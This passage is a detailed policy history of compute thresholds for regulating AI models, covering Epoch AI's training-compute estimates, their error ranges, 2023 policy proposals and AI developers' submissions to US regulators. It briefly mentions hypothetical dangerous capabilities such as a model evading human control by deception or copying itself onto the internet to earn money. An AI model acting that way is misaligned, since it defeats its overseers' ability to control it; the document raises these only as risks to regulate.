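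Researchers who wrote about thresholds after the laws existed used a faster rate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the growth of training compute at about four times a year since 2010, citing both the 2022 paper and Epoch. At that pace, the compute used to train the largest models takes about 20 months to grow from the EU threshold to the US one. Heim and Koessler concluded that the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, since a year of growth outweighs most differences in how it is counted. This is a fair point about the largest models, but it helps less when a model is close to a threshold and the company has to know whether it must notify anyone.

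### The Epoch database

Jaime Sevilla, the 2022 paper's lead author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that the project began when he and Pablo Villalobos noted down the size and resources of about a hundred important papers. He said there was "a lot of guesswork involved" and described it as detective work to find out which chips a company had used and for how long. Epoch AI, where he now works, has kept the dataset going.

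Epoch AI has changed its criteria for a "notable" model. Its earlier *Epoch Database Guide* required more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical relevance or significant use. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now requires more than 5,000 citations for the first criterion and defines significant use as over a million monthly users. It also adds two criteria, the discretion of Epoch's staff and a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

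Because cost is closely tied to compute, the cost criterion means a model can now become notable by using a lot of compute, so any growth rate for notable models partly reflects the rule. Epoch's pages are also inconsistent. The Epoch AI database page still includes the 1,000-citation rule in one paragraph, and it counts a model as "frontier" if it was in the top ten by compute at release, while *Records* uses the top five.

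### How Epoch arrived at 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute. Epoch AI used the chip-time method to estimate that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It acknowledges in its documentation that the hardware and training time figures come from secondhand reporting.

The figure is easy to reproduce approximately. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an Epoch publication, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. Unconfirmed reports put the hardware at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. With 95 days of training and utilisation of one third, the calculation is:

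25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × (95 × 86,400) × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

Epoch may have used somewhat different inputs. At 50% utilisation, the same chips and days would give 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Alleged leaks about GPT-4's design describe about 280 billion parameters active for each token and about 13 trillion training tokens. Counting operations from those figures gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the claims about the hardware and the design may come from the same few sources.

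The number circulated widely before either legal text was final. Matuschak (2023) had recorded it by 13 July 2023 in *GPT-4*, a page of personal study notes. Tamay (2022) had asked forecasters on the site Metaculus to predict the figure in *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. Their combined forecast was 1.3 × 10^25. The question closed on 23 October 2023, a week before Biden signed the executive order, with an official result of 2.1 × 10^25. Bas reprinted Epoch's figure in his note to EU policymakers. American and European drafters could therefore have found the estimate easily, but that does not show they used it.

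### How wide the error is

Epoch sorts its estimates into three confidence levels. The 90% interval is within a factor of 3 for "Confident" estimates, 10 for "Likely" ones and about 31 for "Speculative" ones. *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative record, while Epoch labels the same estimate "low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 operations. The Decoder reported that Epoch researchers put GPT-4's training between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. These bounds match the EU and US thresholds, probably because everyone involved rounded to powers of ten.

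The table shows what different margins of error would mean for the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The last two columns are calculated by treating each margin as a 90% interval and assuming that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on Epoch's estimate.

| Error factor | Range for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Chance it was below 10^25 | Chance it was above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
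| 2 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 13% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.2 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^26 | 22% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 | 30% | 13% |
| 31 | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 | 36% | 23% |

If the compute estimate for GPT-4 is off by at most a factor of two, the model is still just above the EU threshold at the low end. A factor of five seems more realistic for an undisclosed model, and it gives a range that includes both the EU and US thresholds. GPT-4 is usually said to exceed the EU threshold, but with that much uncertainty there would be about a one-in-five chance that it fell below. Epoch's widest error range is probably too wide for GPT-4, since the reported cluster size and training time limit how far off the estimate can be. Still, nobody outside OpenAI could have verified that GPT-4 was above 10^25 FLOP to the standard that a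 legal dispute would need.

A lawmaker who chose 10^25 for the EU threshold to include GPT-4 left a margin of only about a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate. The US threshold was safer as a line above existing models, with a margin of nearly a factor of five. Once a threshold is law, Epoch's error doesn't affect companies, because each counts its operations from its own records. But a regulator who suspected that a company near the threshold had failed to notify could not settle the question with an outside estimate.

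The company's count may also cover slightly different work. Epoch estimates the compute for a model's final training run, including any earlier model it was built on, and records fine-tuning separately. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler wrote that there was no standard way to measure training compute. They preferred to leave fine-tuning out, partly because it usually adds only about 1%, though they knew of one large model where it added 14%. Nobody outside a company can easily tell how much compute it used to generate synthetic data.

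### Working backwards from test scores

Epoch doesn't know the size or training hardware of some closed models, so it estimates their compute from benchmark scores. It collects scores for models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. The final figure is the median across benchmarks. Epoch fits the curves only to fairly efficient models, because improved methods let newer models reach the same score with less compute.

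Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error it published for a single model was for DeepSeek-V2, which it estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

Compute estimates based on test scores can't count as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they already assume it does. Epoch warns against using them that way and labels them so that researchers can exclude them. The AI Act presumes high capabilities from a model's compute, but an outsider who uses test scores to argue that a closed model is probably above 10^25 FLOP is inferring compute from capabilities. The resulting figure gives no information about the model's capabilities beyond the scores.

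### The database in 2025 and 2026

The database had grown from 123 models to 3,545 by 13 June 2026. Epoch's *Records* page gives a total of 3,731, of which 1,128 are notable. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018.

The gaps in the estimates are worst for the models that matter most to the thresholds. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro were all trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it gives no number for any of them. Test scores are not a reliable way to estimate training compute for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because these models use extra compute when answering, which changes the relationship between the two. Epoch judged them to be above the threshold from the earlier model each was probably based on and the number of chips the company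 had. It also listed 22 other models that it thought were below the threshold, though it couldn't rule out that they were above it.

When Epoch does estimate a closed model's training compute, the evidence can be thin. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used benchmark scores and Amodei's remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For Claude Opus 4, it used the probable size of Anthropic's other models to estimate 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the old US threshold of 10^26.

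Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 show how quickly uncertainty builds up in the chip-time method. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that training took 90 to 165 days. Together, these ranges imply 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the highest total is more than four times the lowest, even before adding the uncertainty about utilisation.

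Epoch AI later argued that GPT-5's final training run had used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total once experiments were included. So even an exact figure for the final run would not cover all the compute a company used to develop a model.

### Epoch's account of how others use its data

Epoch has an interest in appearing useful to governments, so any claim it makes about its influence would need support from the governments themselves. Its public claims are modest. An older Epoch AI page lists the projects that used the database: the 2022 paper, Epoch's own dashboard of trends, and a history of AI by the website Our World in Data. No government is on the list, but that is little evidence about whether governments used the data, since officials who consulted it would have had no reason to tell Epoch.

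Epoch AI's later pages mention regulation mainly to explain which models they count. *Data on AI Models* gives the number of models above 10^25 operations as of June 2025 and notes that such models would face extra duties under the AI Act. The Epoch AI database page defines large-scale models as those above 10^23 operations and says that some regulatory frameworks use this figure. In the US order, 10^23 applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both pages came after the rules they mention, so they show that legal thresholds shaped how Epoch presents its data, but they are not evidence that Epoch's work influenced the thresholds.

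The author lists are better evidence of a connection between the dataset and policy, because they show that some people who argued for thresholds knew the estimates at first hand. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, co-wrote the 2022 paper and later the 2024 defence of compute thresholds with Leonie Koessler. The 2022 paper's acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of a 2023 paper that Heim and Koessler list among the few to suggest compute thresholds.

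## The policy papers that proposed a compute threshold and what it was for

Researchers had been proposing compute thresholds in print for several months before Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, and only these early proposals could have influenced it. The longest defences of compute thresholds came out in 2024 and 2025, after the US and EU had settled on their numbers. They give detailed reasons for having a threshold, but they aren't evidence of why officials picked 10^26 or 10^25.

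### The 10^26 example of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the most detailed early proposal. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note on the first page, they did not necessarily endorse every claim. One co-author, Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. The authors thanked Lennart Heim, who had co-written the 2022 dataset paper, and Jack Clark, whom OpenAI's scaling-law team had also thanked.

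"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave four examples of such dangers: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Biden's executive order later used versions of all but the disinformation example in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

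The authors admitted that a regulator would need a more precise definition, and they looked for one in an appendix. They wanted it to cover only models that a regulator had good reason to think dangerous, and they wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply. The second aim favoured inputs such as data, algorithms and compute over test results, which exist only once there is a model to test.

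Nobody had a rigorous way to predict from these inputs whether a model would be dangerous, and the authors did not think any general model had yet become dangerous enough. "In light of this uncertainty, we do not have a definite recommendation," they wrote, and listed some options.

One option in the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" was to assume that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", had the potential for dangerous capabilities. The paper argued that compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, and so probably with the chance of dangerous ones. A compute threshold is also simple and objective, developers can work out in advance whether their models will exceed it, and a company that can afford so much compute can probably afford to comply.

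Another option was to regulate only models likely to perform better than those that had already passed safety tests. That bar would rise as stronger models passed. But the regulator would have to predict which of two models would perform better, and a model trained with less compute and less data can still outperform another if it uses a better algorithm.

The authors used 10^26 again a few paragraphs later, this time as the threshold for an exemption. They expected any definition to cover too many models, so they wanted clear exemptions for those with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. They suggested initially exempting all models below "(say) 1E26 FLOP", mainly so that small and academic developers would not have to wonder whether the rules applied to them. In a footnote, they estimated that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more, using price estimates from Epoch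 AI and one other source.

A rule that only exempted models below 10^26 FLOP would let a regulator decide which models above that line to cover. A rule that only presumed models above the line were dangerous would let a regulator look for dangerous models below it too. The executive order used the 10^26 line as both an exemption and a presumption of danger.

Both uses of 10^26 are already in the paper's first version, published almost four months before Biden signed the order. CNAS's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a page on the website of the Center for a New American Security, dates the paper to 6 July 2023. Later writers often cite a revision dated 7 November, a week after the order, so the paper can appear to have taken the number from the order.

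The authors also recognized that a fixed threshold would work less well over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the same compute. They suggested lowering it by a formula tied to new models' performance on standard benchmarks, much as US law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. If benchmarks showed that developers needed half as much compute each year for the same performance, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two, and would reach the EU's 10^25 after about three years and four months. The order and the AI Act both left changes to officials instead of adopting such a formula.

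A company could also openly release a model trained just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it past 10^26 FLOP. The authors suggested some minimal requirements for openly releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, starting at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP.

This paper is good evidence that research shaped the proposals for a threshold. It has a second appendix on scaling laws, reproduces a graph of training compute over time, and uses Epoch's figures to estimate the cost of 10^26 operations. Scaling laws supported the choice of compute as the measure, and Epoch's figures showed what 10^26 operations would cost, but neither explains why the authors chose that number as their example instead of 5 × 10^25 or 10^27. The closest they come to giving a reason is their advice that regulators should assume the next generation of models could be dangerous, although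 existing ones did not seem to be. A threshold about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 fits that advice, though they did not make that comparison when they suggested the number.

### A registry and a series of workshops

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published on 12 July 2023, proposed that governments keep a registry of the largest generative models. Gillian Hadfield had also contributed to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published six days earlier. The registry would cover models above a threshold based on both capabilities and size, such as parameters or training compute. The threshold would be "near and slightly above" the capabilities of GPT-4, but the proposal gave no FLOP figure. Rounding Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute up to the next power of ten gives 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold of 3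 × 10^25 would also have fit the proposal.

Developers would have to confidentially report a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry, but would not hand over the model itself. Governments would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield and her co-authors suggested that the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first, and that existing laws might allow it to start without action by Congress. Biden's order did use an existing law to have Commerce collect reports, but it did not ban unreported models.

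The registry was meant to show who was building what. Governments knew only what companies chose to disclose, and companies could only guess about their rivals. Registration would not necessarily bring any other duties, whereas the draft EU AI Act of the time would have required developers to register details in a public database and meet other requirements. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a report written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, later developed the idea into a framework for national governments.

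Over the same summer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) held a series of workshops on how to define and regulate frontier AI. Participants included supporters and sceptics of regulation, and Microsoft and OpenAI staff took part as technical contributors. CNAS experts had also sent the White House science office advice on frontier models on 20 July, in *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023).

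Toner, of CSET, and Fist, of CNAS, wrote up the lessons they drew from the workshops, probably in late September or October 2023. They discussed responsible scaling policies, a type of company safety plan that Anthropic published on 19 September, but did not mention the executive order. The write-up may therefore have come too late to affect the order's drafting, though officials could have heard the same ideas from participants earlier.

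Toner and Fist pointed out that people used "frontier AI" in two ways. Some meant models at or beyond the current state of the art, a group that changes as the field advances. Others, including Anderljung and colleagues, meant models above a certain level of risk, which would eventually include many far behind the newest. Toner and Fist thought the state-of-the-art definition was more feasible. Because nobody knew where general models were heading, they wanted governments to start by watching the newest ones.

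A compute threshold meant to mark a level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, as in the formula that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, while one meant to mark the state of the art should rise with the largest training runs. A law that doesn't specify which aim it has gives officials no clear instruction about when or how to change the number.

Toner and Fist thought compute could help define frontier AI but was unlikely to be a complete solution. New methods might use compute differently, and strict rules would encourage companies to count it creatively. They compared this incentive to the one created by the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large sums into smaller ones. Workshop participants suggested adding other criteria, such as benchmark scores, the money or energy that went into a model, or how widely people used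 it.

A regulator could combine these criteria by setting a very high compute threshold and adding other models case by case, or by covering many models and letting companies show that theirs should be exempt. The EU AI Act does some of both, while the US order had only a high threshold.

The workshops also discussed what should happen once a model crossed the threshold. Toner and Fist thought it was too early for most requirements, including licences and mandatory safety tests, because developers had no agreed set of tests and agencies had little expertise in AI. They considered reporting "shovel-ready". Companies would tell the government how much compute a model needed, how it was built, how it performed, and how they managed risk and security. The order's reporting rules took a similar approach.

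### Numbers in circulation before the order

The proposals made before Biden's order used very different numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists many of them. The earliest was from Jason Matheny of RAND, a US research organisation. In a statement to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, *Artificial Intelligence: Challenges and Opportunities for the Department of Defense*, he proposed requiring companies to report training runs above 10^27 operations. According to Defense Daily, Matheny also suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. Biden's order relied on the same law.

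Another RAND witness, Alstott (2023), proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations to a different Senate subcommittee on 19 September, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. The same month, Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of the Future Society, a think tank, suggested tiers starting at 10^21 operations. Duties would grow with compute, and the government might prohibit development above 10^26.

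In October, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute, and suggested setting the threshold at the level used for the foundation models of the time. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, asked a UN advisory body to support a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium at the same level, but their paper is dated 31 October, a day after the order.

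| Date in 2023 | Proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Purpose or effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 April | Matheny | 10^27 | Report the training run |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26, as an example | Possible regulation above, exemption below |
| 12 July | Hadfield and colleagues | No figure, slightly above GPT-4's capabilities | Register in confidence |
| September | Moës and Ryan | 10^21, 10^23 and 10^26 | Growing duties, with a possible ban at the top |
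| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 | Initial line above models already in use |
| 18 October | Campaign for AI Safety | 10^24 | Ban on training |
| 20 October | Egan and Heim | Level of current foundation models | Identity checks by cloud companies |

At least three public proposals made before the order used 10^26, but for different purposes. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it partly to avoid burdening smaller developers, while Moës and Ryan suggested it as a point where development might have to stop. The drafters could have taken the number from any of these proposals without accepting the reason for it, so its presence in the order doesn't show which source, if any, they used.

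### The premises and their support

The later papers set out the argument for compute thresholds more fully. Heim and Koessler (2024) listed six useful features of training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues gave a very similar list. Both lists include the premises that Anderljung and colleagues relied on in 2023. The table groups the premises by the kind of support they have.

| Premise | Support | Main doubt |
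| --- | --- | --- |
| More training compute lowers a model's loss | Controlled experiments | New training methods could break the pattern |
| Lower loss brings greater capability | Experiments, with exceptions | Nobody can reliably predict individual abilities |
| Greater capability brings greater possible harm | Judgement | Harm also depends on attackers, defences and use |
| Developers know the compute before training | Industry practice | The final total can differ from the plan |
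| Regulators can measure and check compute | Arithmetic and company records | No standard method of counting exists |
| Developers cannot easily get round the threshold | Judgement | Companies may count creatively |
| High cost spares small developers | Price data | Compute gets cheaper |

The first three premises link compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" because each of these correlations is imperfect. If the relationships are linear and the errors at each step are independent, the correlation between compute and risk is the product of the three correlations. With made-up values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.38, so differences in compute would account for only about 14% of the variation in risk (0.38 squared). Nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk, so the real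 figure could be much higher or lower.

The experiments best support the step from compute to loss. Anderljung and colleagues discussed the "mirage" argument about the step from loss to capability, which holds that sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. They replied that a smoother score helps with forecasting only if someone knows in advance which one to use. They asked whether a wrong answer to a maths problem is "less wrong" if it is numerically close or if it results from a single mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. The choice would change the forecast of when a model will start getting the answers right.

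The step from capability to harm has the least evidence behind it. Heim and Koessler gave two reasons to expect more capable models to cause more harm. Such models can do more damage if misused or if they pursue the wrong goals, and people will use them more widely and rely on them more, so mistakes will affect more people. But in a footnote they acknowledged that more capable models may also be more accurate and harder to manipulate, and wrote that it was impossible to say which effect was larger. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope, none of which scaling experiments measure.

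Developers plan their compute before a large training run because the run is so expensive, which supports the premise that they can know in advance whether a rule will apply. Heim and Koessler added that cloud companies could confirm a customer's total compute without seeing its data or model design. Pistillo and colleagues cited *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry and colleagues, February 2024) for the same point.

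Toner and Fist were more worried about avoidance than Heim and Koessler. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will get a weaker and therefore less risky model, so the avoidance defeats itself. This is true if the developer uses the same methods with less compute. It doesn't apply to a company that reaches the same capability by leaving some of the work out of its count, or by making the model use more compute when it answers questions. Pistillo and colleagues noted that developers could use the second method to get equally capable systems from less training compute.

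Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, counting only the hardware for the final run. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they called optimistic. The chip's peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second, so the $70 million figure implies that the chips run at about 70% of peak. At 40%, the middle of the range that Epoch considers typical, the cost would be about $125 million, close to the estimate in the 2023 paper.

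The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP spared almost all small developers in 2023. The EU threshold of 10^25 costs a tenth as much to reach, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Heim and Koessler cited an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of reaching either threshold would fall to a tenth in about seven years.

A small group of people wrote many of these papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent papers would be. Heim co-wrote the papers with Egan, with Koessler and with Pistillo. Fist and Hadfield co-wrote the July 2023 paper, whose acknowledgments include Heim and Toner. Pistillo and colleagues thanked Koessler and Cullen O'Keefe, another co-author of the July paper. Heim and Koessler listed only four earlier papers that suggested training compute thresholds, and Heim was an author of at least two of them.

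### What the threshold was supposed to do

These authors wanted compute thresholds mainly for sorting models. Their papers give a threshold several functions:

- **A first filter.** It separates the few models that deserve attention from the many that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm.
- **A trigger for reporting.** Companies above it tell the government what they are training, so that officials can see what is coming.
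- **A trigger for evaluation.** Companies above it test their models for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks.
- **A reason for temporary precautions.** A company might protect a model's weights against theft during training, before anyone can test the model, and relax the protection later if tests show that the model is safe.
- **An exemption for everyone else.** Developers below it know that the rules do not apply to them.

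Heim and Koessler compared the filter with existing rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site more closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. Crossing either threshold does not prove that there is a problem.

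These researchers rejected using compute as a measure of risk or as grounds for a final decision about a model. Heim and Koessler argued that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a company must keep in place. They preferred capability tests for this purpose because the tests are more closely tied to the actual risk, though they cost more and come later. Pistillo and colleagues similarly wanted a threshold to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way to update it.

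Estimating the risk directly would be better still in principle, but there is little historical data on harm from general AI models and such harm could happen in very many ways, so any estimate has to rely on expert judgement. Heim and Koessler drew here on *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler and other colleagues, which concluded that risk estimates should inform decisions about safety measures for now but not determine them. A regulator would therefore use compute to choose which models to examine, then capability tests and risk estimates to decide what to do about them.

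The papers also argued for limits on what compute thresholds should cover. Rules on discrimination in hiring should depend on how an employer uses a system, they argued, and rules on copyright and privacy should apply to models of any size. Heim and Koessler thought that liability for harm should not depend on a compute threshold either. Pistillo and colleagues suggested that a judge might consider compute as one factor in deciding whether a developer could have foreseen the harm.

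Some people did want to regulate on compute alone. The Campaign for AI Safety proposed banning training above 10^24 FLOP, regardless of how the model performed in tests. Even Heim made an exception for very high thresholds that affect only a few rich companies, such as the one for the identity checks that he and Egan proposed for cloud providers. The more serious the consequence of crossing a threshold, the more the argument for it depends on the premise that greater capability leads to harm, which no experiments support.

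The US order works well as a filter, because crossing 10^26 FLOP led only to reporting. The EU case is less clear, because providers above 10^25 also have to reduce risks and secure their models. Heim and Koessler thought this was still mostly consistent with a filter, as long as the codes of practice under the Act distinguished between more and less risky models. They also relied on providers being able to argue that their models didn't belong in the class. If these arguments seldom succeed, classification will depend on compute much more than they wanted.

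### Where to set the line

Heim and Koessler described three places where a regulator could set a threshold, using the range of models in mid-2024:

| Position | Training compute (FLOP) | Reason for choosing it | Risk of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the largest existing models | 10^26 to 10^27 | New models may have dangers that nobody has seen | May miss dangerous models |
| Among the largest existing models | 10^25 to 10^26 | Current models may show early warning signs | Covers more models that turn out to be safe |
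| Below them | 10^24 to 10^25 | Leaves a wide margin of safety | Burdens many harmless developers |

Heim and Koessler placed the US order in the first row of their table and the EU AI Act in the second. In their view, a regulator should choose 10^25 if it thinks models like GPT-4 already need oversight, and 10^26 if it thinks no existing model is worrying. These reasons would justify the numbers, but they are not a report of what the drafters thought, and Heim and Koessler cited no drafter for them.

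They also allowed for improvements after the main training run. According to research they cited, fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about an order of magnitude lower as a buffer against such improvements. A regulator concerned about models at 10^26 would then set the threshold at 10^25, which matches the gap between the US and EU numbers. But they made this suggestion in 2024, and it doesn't explain why the numbers differ.

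Heim and Koessler argued that stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold, all else being equal. The US and EU rules did the opposite, with the EU attaching heavier duties to its lower threshold. That makes more sense if the aim was to cover the leading models already on the market.

Some of their arguments favor raising a threshold over time and others favor lowering it, as do the AI Act's own listed reasons for an amendment. They expected a threshold set low out of caution to rise as governments learned which models were harmless. They mentioned that a law could also tie the threshold to the compute of the largest model of the day, or to a tenth of it. This would keep the focus on the newest models, but a model that was still just as dangerous could drop out of coverage because a rival had trained a larger one.

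Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. One of the main attractions of a compute threshold is that it spares small companies, and covering only large developers would do this more directly.

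## What AI developers told governments in 2023

Several of the largest AI developers made proposals between February and July 2023, before Biden signed the order and while the EU was still negotiating. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the government to license the most capable models but gave no figure to define them. Google opposed a new AI agency. Anthropic proposed that companies register training runs above 10^26 operations, about a month before Anderljung and colleagues published the same number as an example.

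Much of the American record comes from an inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. On 13 April 2023, NTIA published 34 questions about audits and other ways to hold AI developers accountable. It received more than 1,450 comments, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. About 48% of the comments submitted in an institutional capacity came from industry, according to NTIA's final report.

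### Licences with compute as a stopgap

In February 2023, OpenAI published a post about its plans for AI that is generally smarter than people. It wrote that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale, but didn't say what scale.

On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license powerful models and could revoke the licences. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he thought lawmakers could use computing power to decide which models to cover, but preferred a threshold based on capabilities. He was reluctant to say which capabilities worried him when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. He told the hearing that compute was the easier measure, and that the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient.

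Six days later, Altman and two other OpenAI founders published a post on governing superintelligence. They suggested that an international body inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

OpenAI went a little further towards compute-based rules in its written answer to NTIA on 12 June, *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). It called the scale of computing that its methods need "a promising basis" for extra duties on "actors like us", but gave no number. The phrase "actors like us" would also fit a rule for whole companies instead of individual models.

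OpenAI supported registration and licensing requirements for "future generations" of the most capable models. Developers could have to register training runs that they expected to produce such models, so that officials would know about them in advance. They could also need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe". Licence holders could have to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security. A few weeks later, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, listed almost the same test among their options.

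Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, had the most detailed plan. Its paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on 25 May, endorsed Altman's call for licences and a new regulator. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the regulator would have to define the class of powerful models that needed a licence, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*.

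Microsoft called training compute a "tractable proxy" for capability, but an imperfect one that algorithmic progress and new designs would probably undermine. It said a threshold based on capabilities that matter for safety and security would last longer but be much harder to define. It therefore suggested that governments might start with a compute threshold and commit to replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order". Biden's order similarly set 10^26 FLOP as an interim condition.

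To get a licence under Microsoft's plan, a developer would have to:

- notify the regulator before large training runs;
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected new capabilities;
- have internal and outside experts test it before release;
- pass several checkpoints along the way;
- monitor the model after release.

Operators of the data centres that run these models would need a licence too. They would have to know who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and might have to report any use of compute large enough to suggest a major training run. The order's similar rules for cloud companies covered only foreign customers.

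Microsoft asked Biden for a different executive order, under which companies that sell critical AI systems to the federal government would confirm that they followed the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

The blueprint leaves it unclear whether GPT-4 would have needed a licence. Microsoft used it as an example of the new class of highly capable models, but also wrote that the aim was not to regulate "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". Microsoft wanted to cover a small number of very advanced models, some of them "redefining the frontier".

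### Anthropic's 10^26

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), whose file name carries the date 6 June, uses the same compute figure for slightly different purposes in its answers to two NTIA questions that were not about compute. One question was about how accountability should follow an AI system through its life, and the other was about what records developers should keep.

In its first answer, Anthropic said that a training run that produces a significantly more capable model should lead to new audits. Because good capability tests did not yet exist, it suggested that runs of at least 10^26 operations could be "a rough proxy for the time being". In its other answer, it proposed that developers register large training runs with their home government before starting them. It wrote that the exact cutoff needed more research, but that "a plausible bar for now would be 10^26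 FLOP or higher".

A developer would confidentially register the model's size and type, the total compute, the expected completion date, a safety plan and risk assessment, procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the staff responsible. The registry would need strong security and legal protection against disclosure, because the combined information would be valuable to thieves and foreign governments. Anthropic also mentioned stricter measures governments could explore, including a registry of advanced AI chips.

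Between these two answers, Anthropic gave NTIA one that seems to contradict them. Asked how the scope of accountability measures should depend on risk, Anthropic said regulators should test what models can do instead of relying on size or compute thresholds, "which change rapidly as the state-of-the-art shifts". It warned that broad rules based mainly on compute would probably cover too many models or too few. It suggested testing whether a model could change the beliefs of a varied group of people, copy itself onto the internet and earn money, or design weapons.

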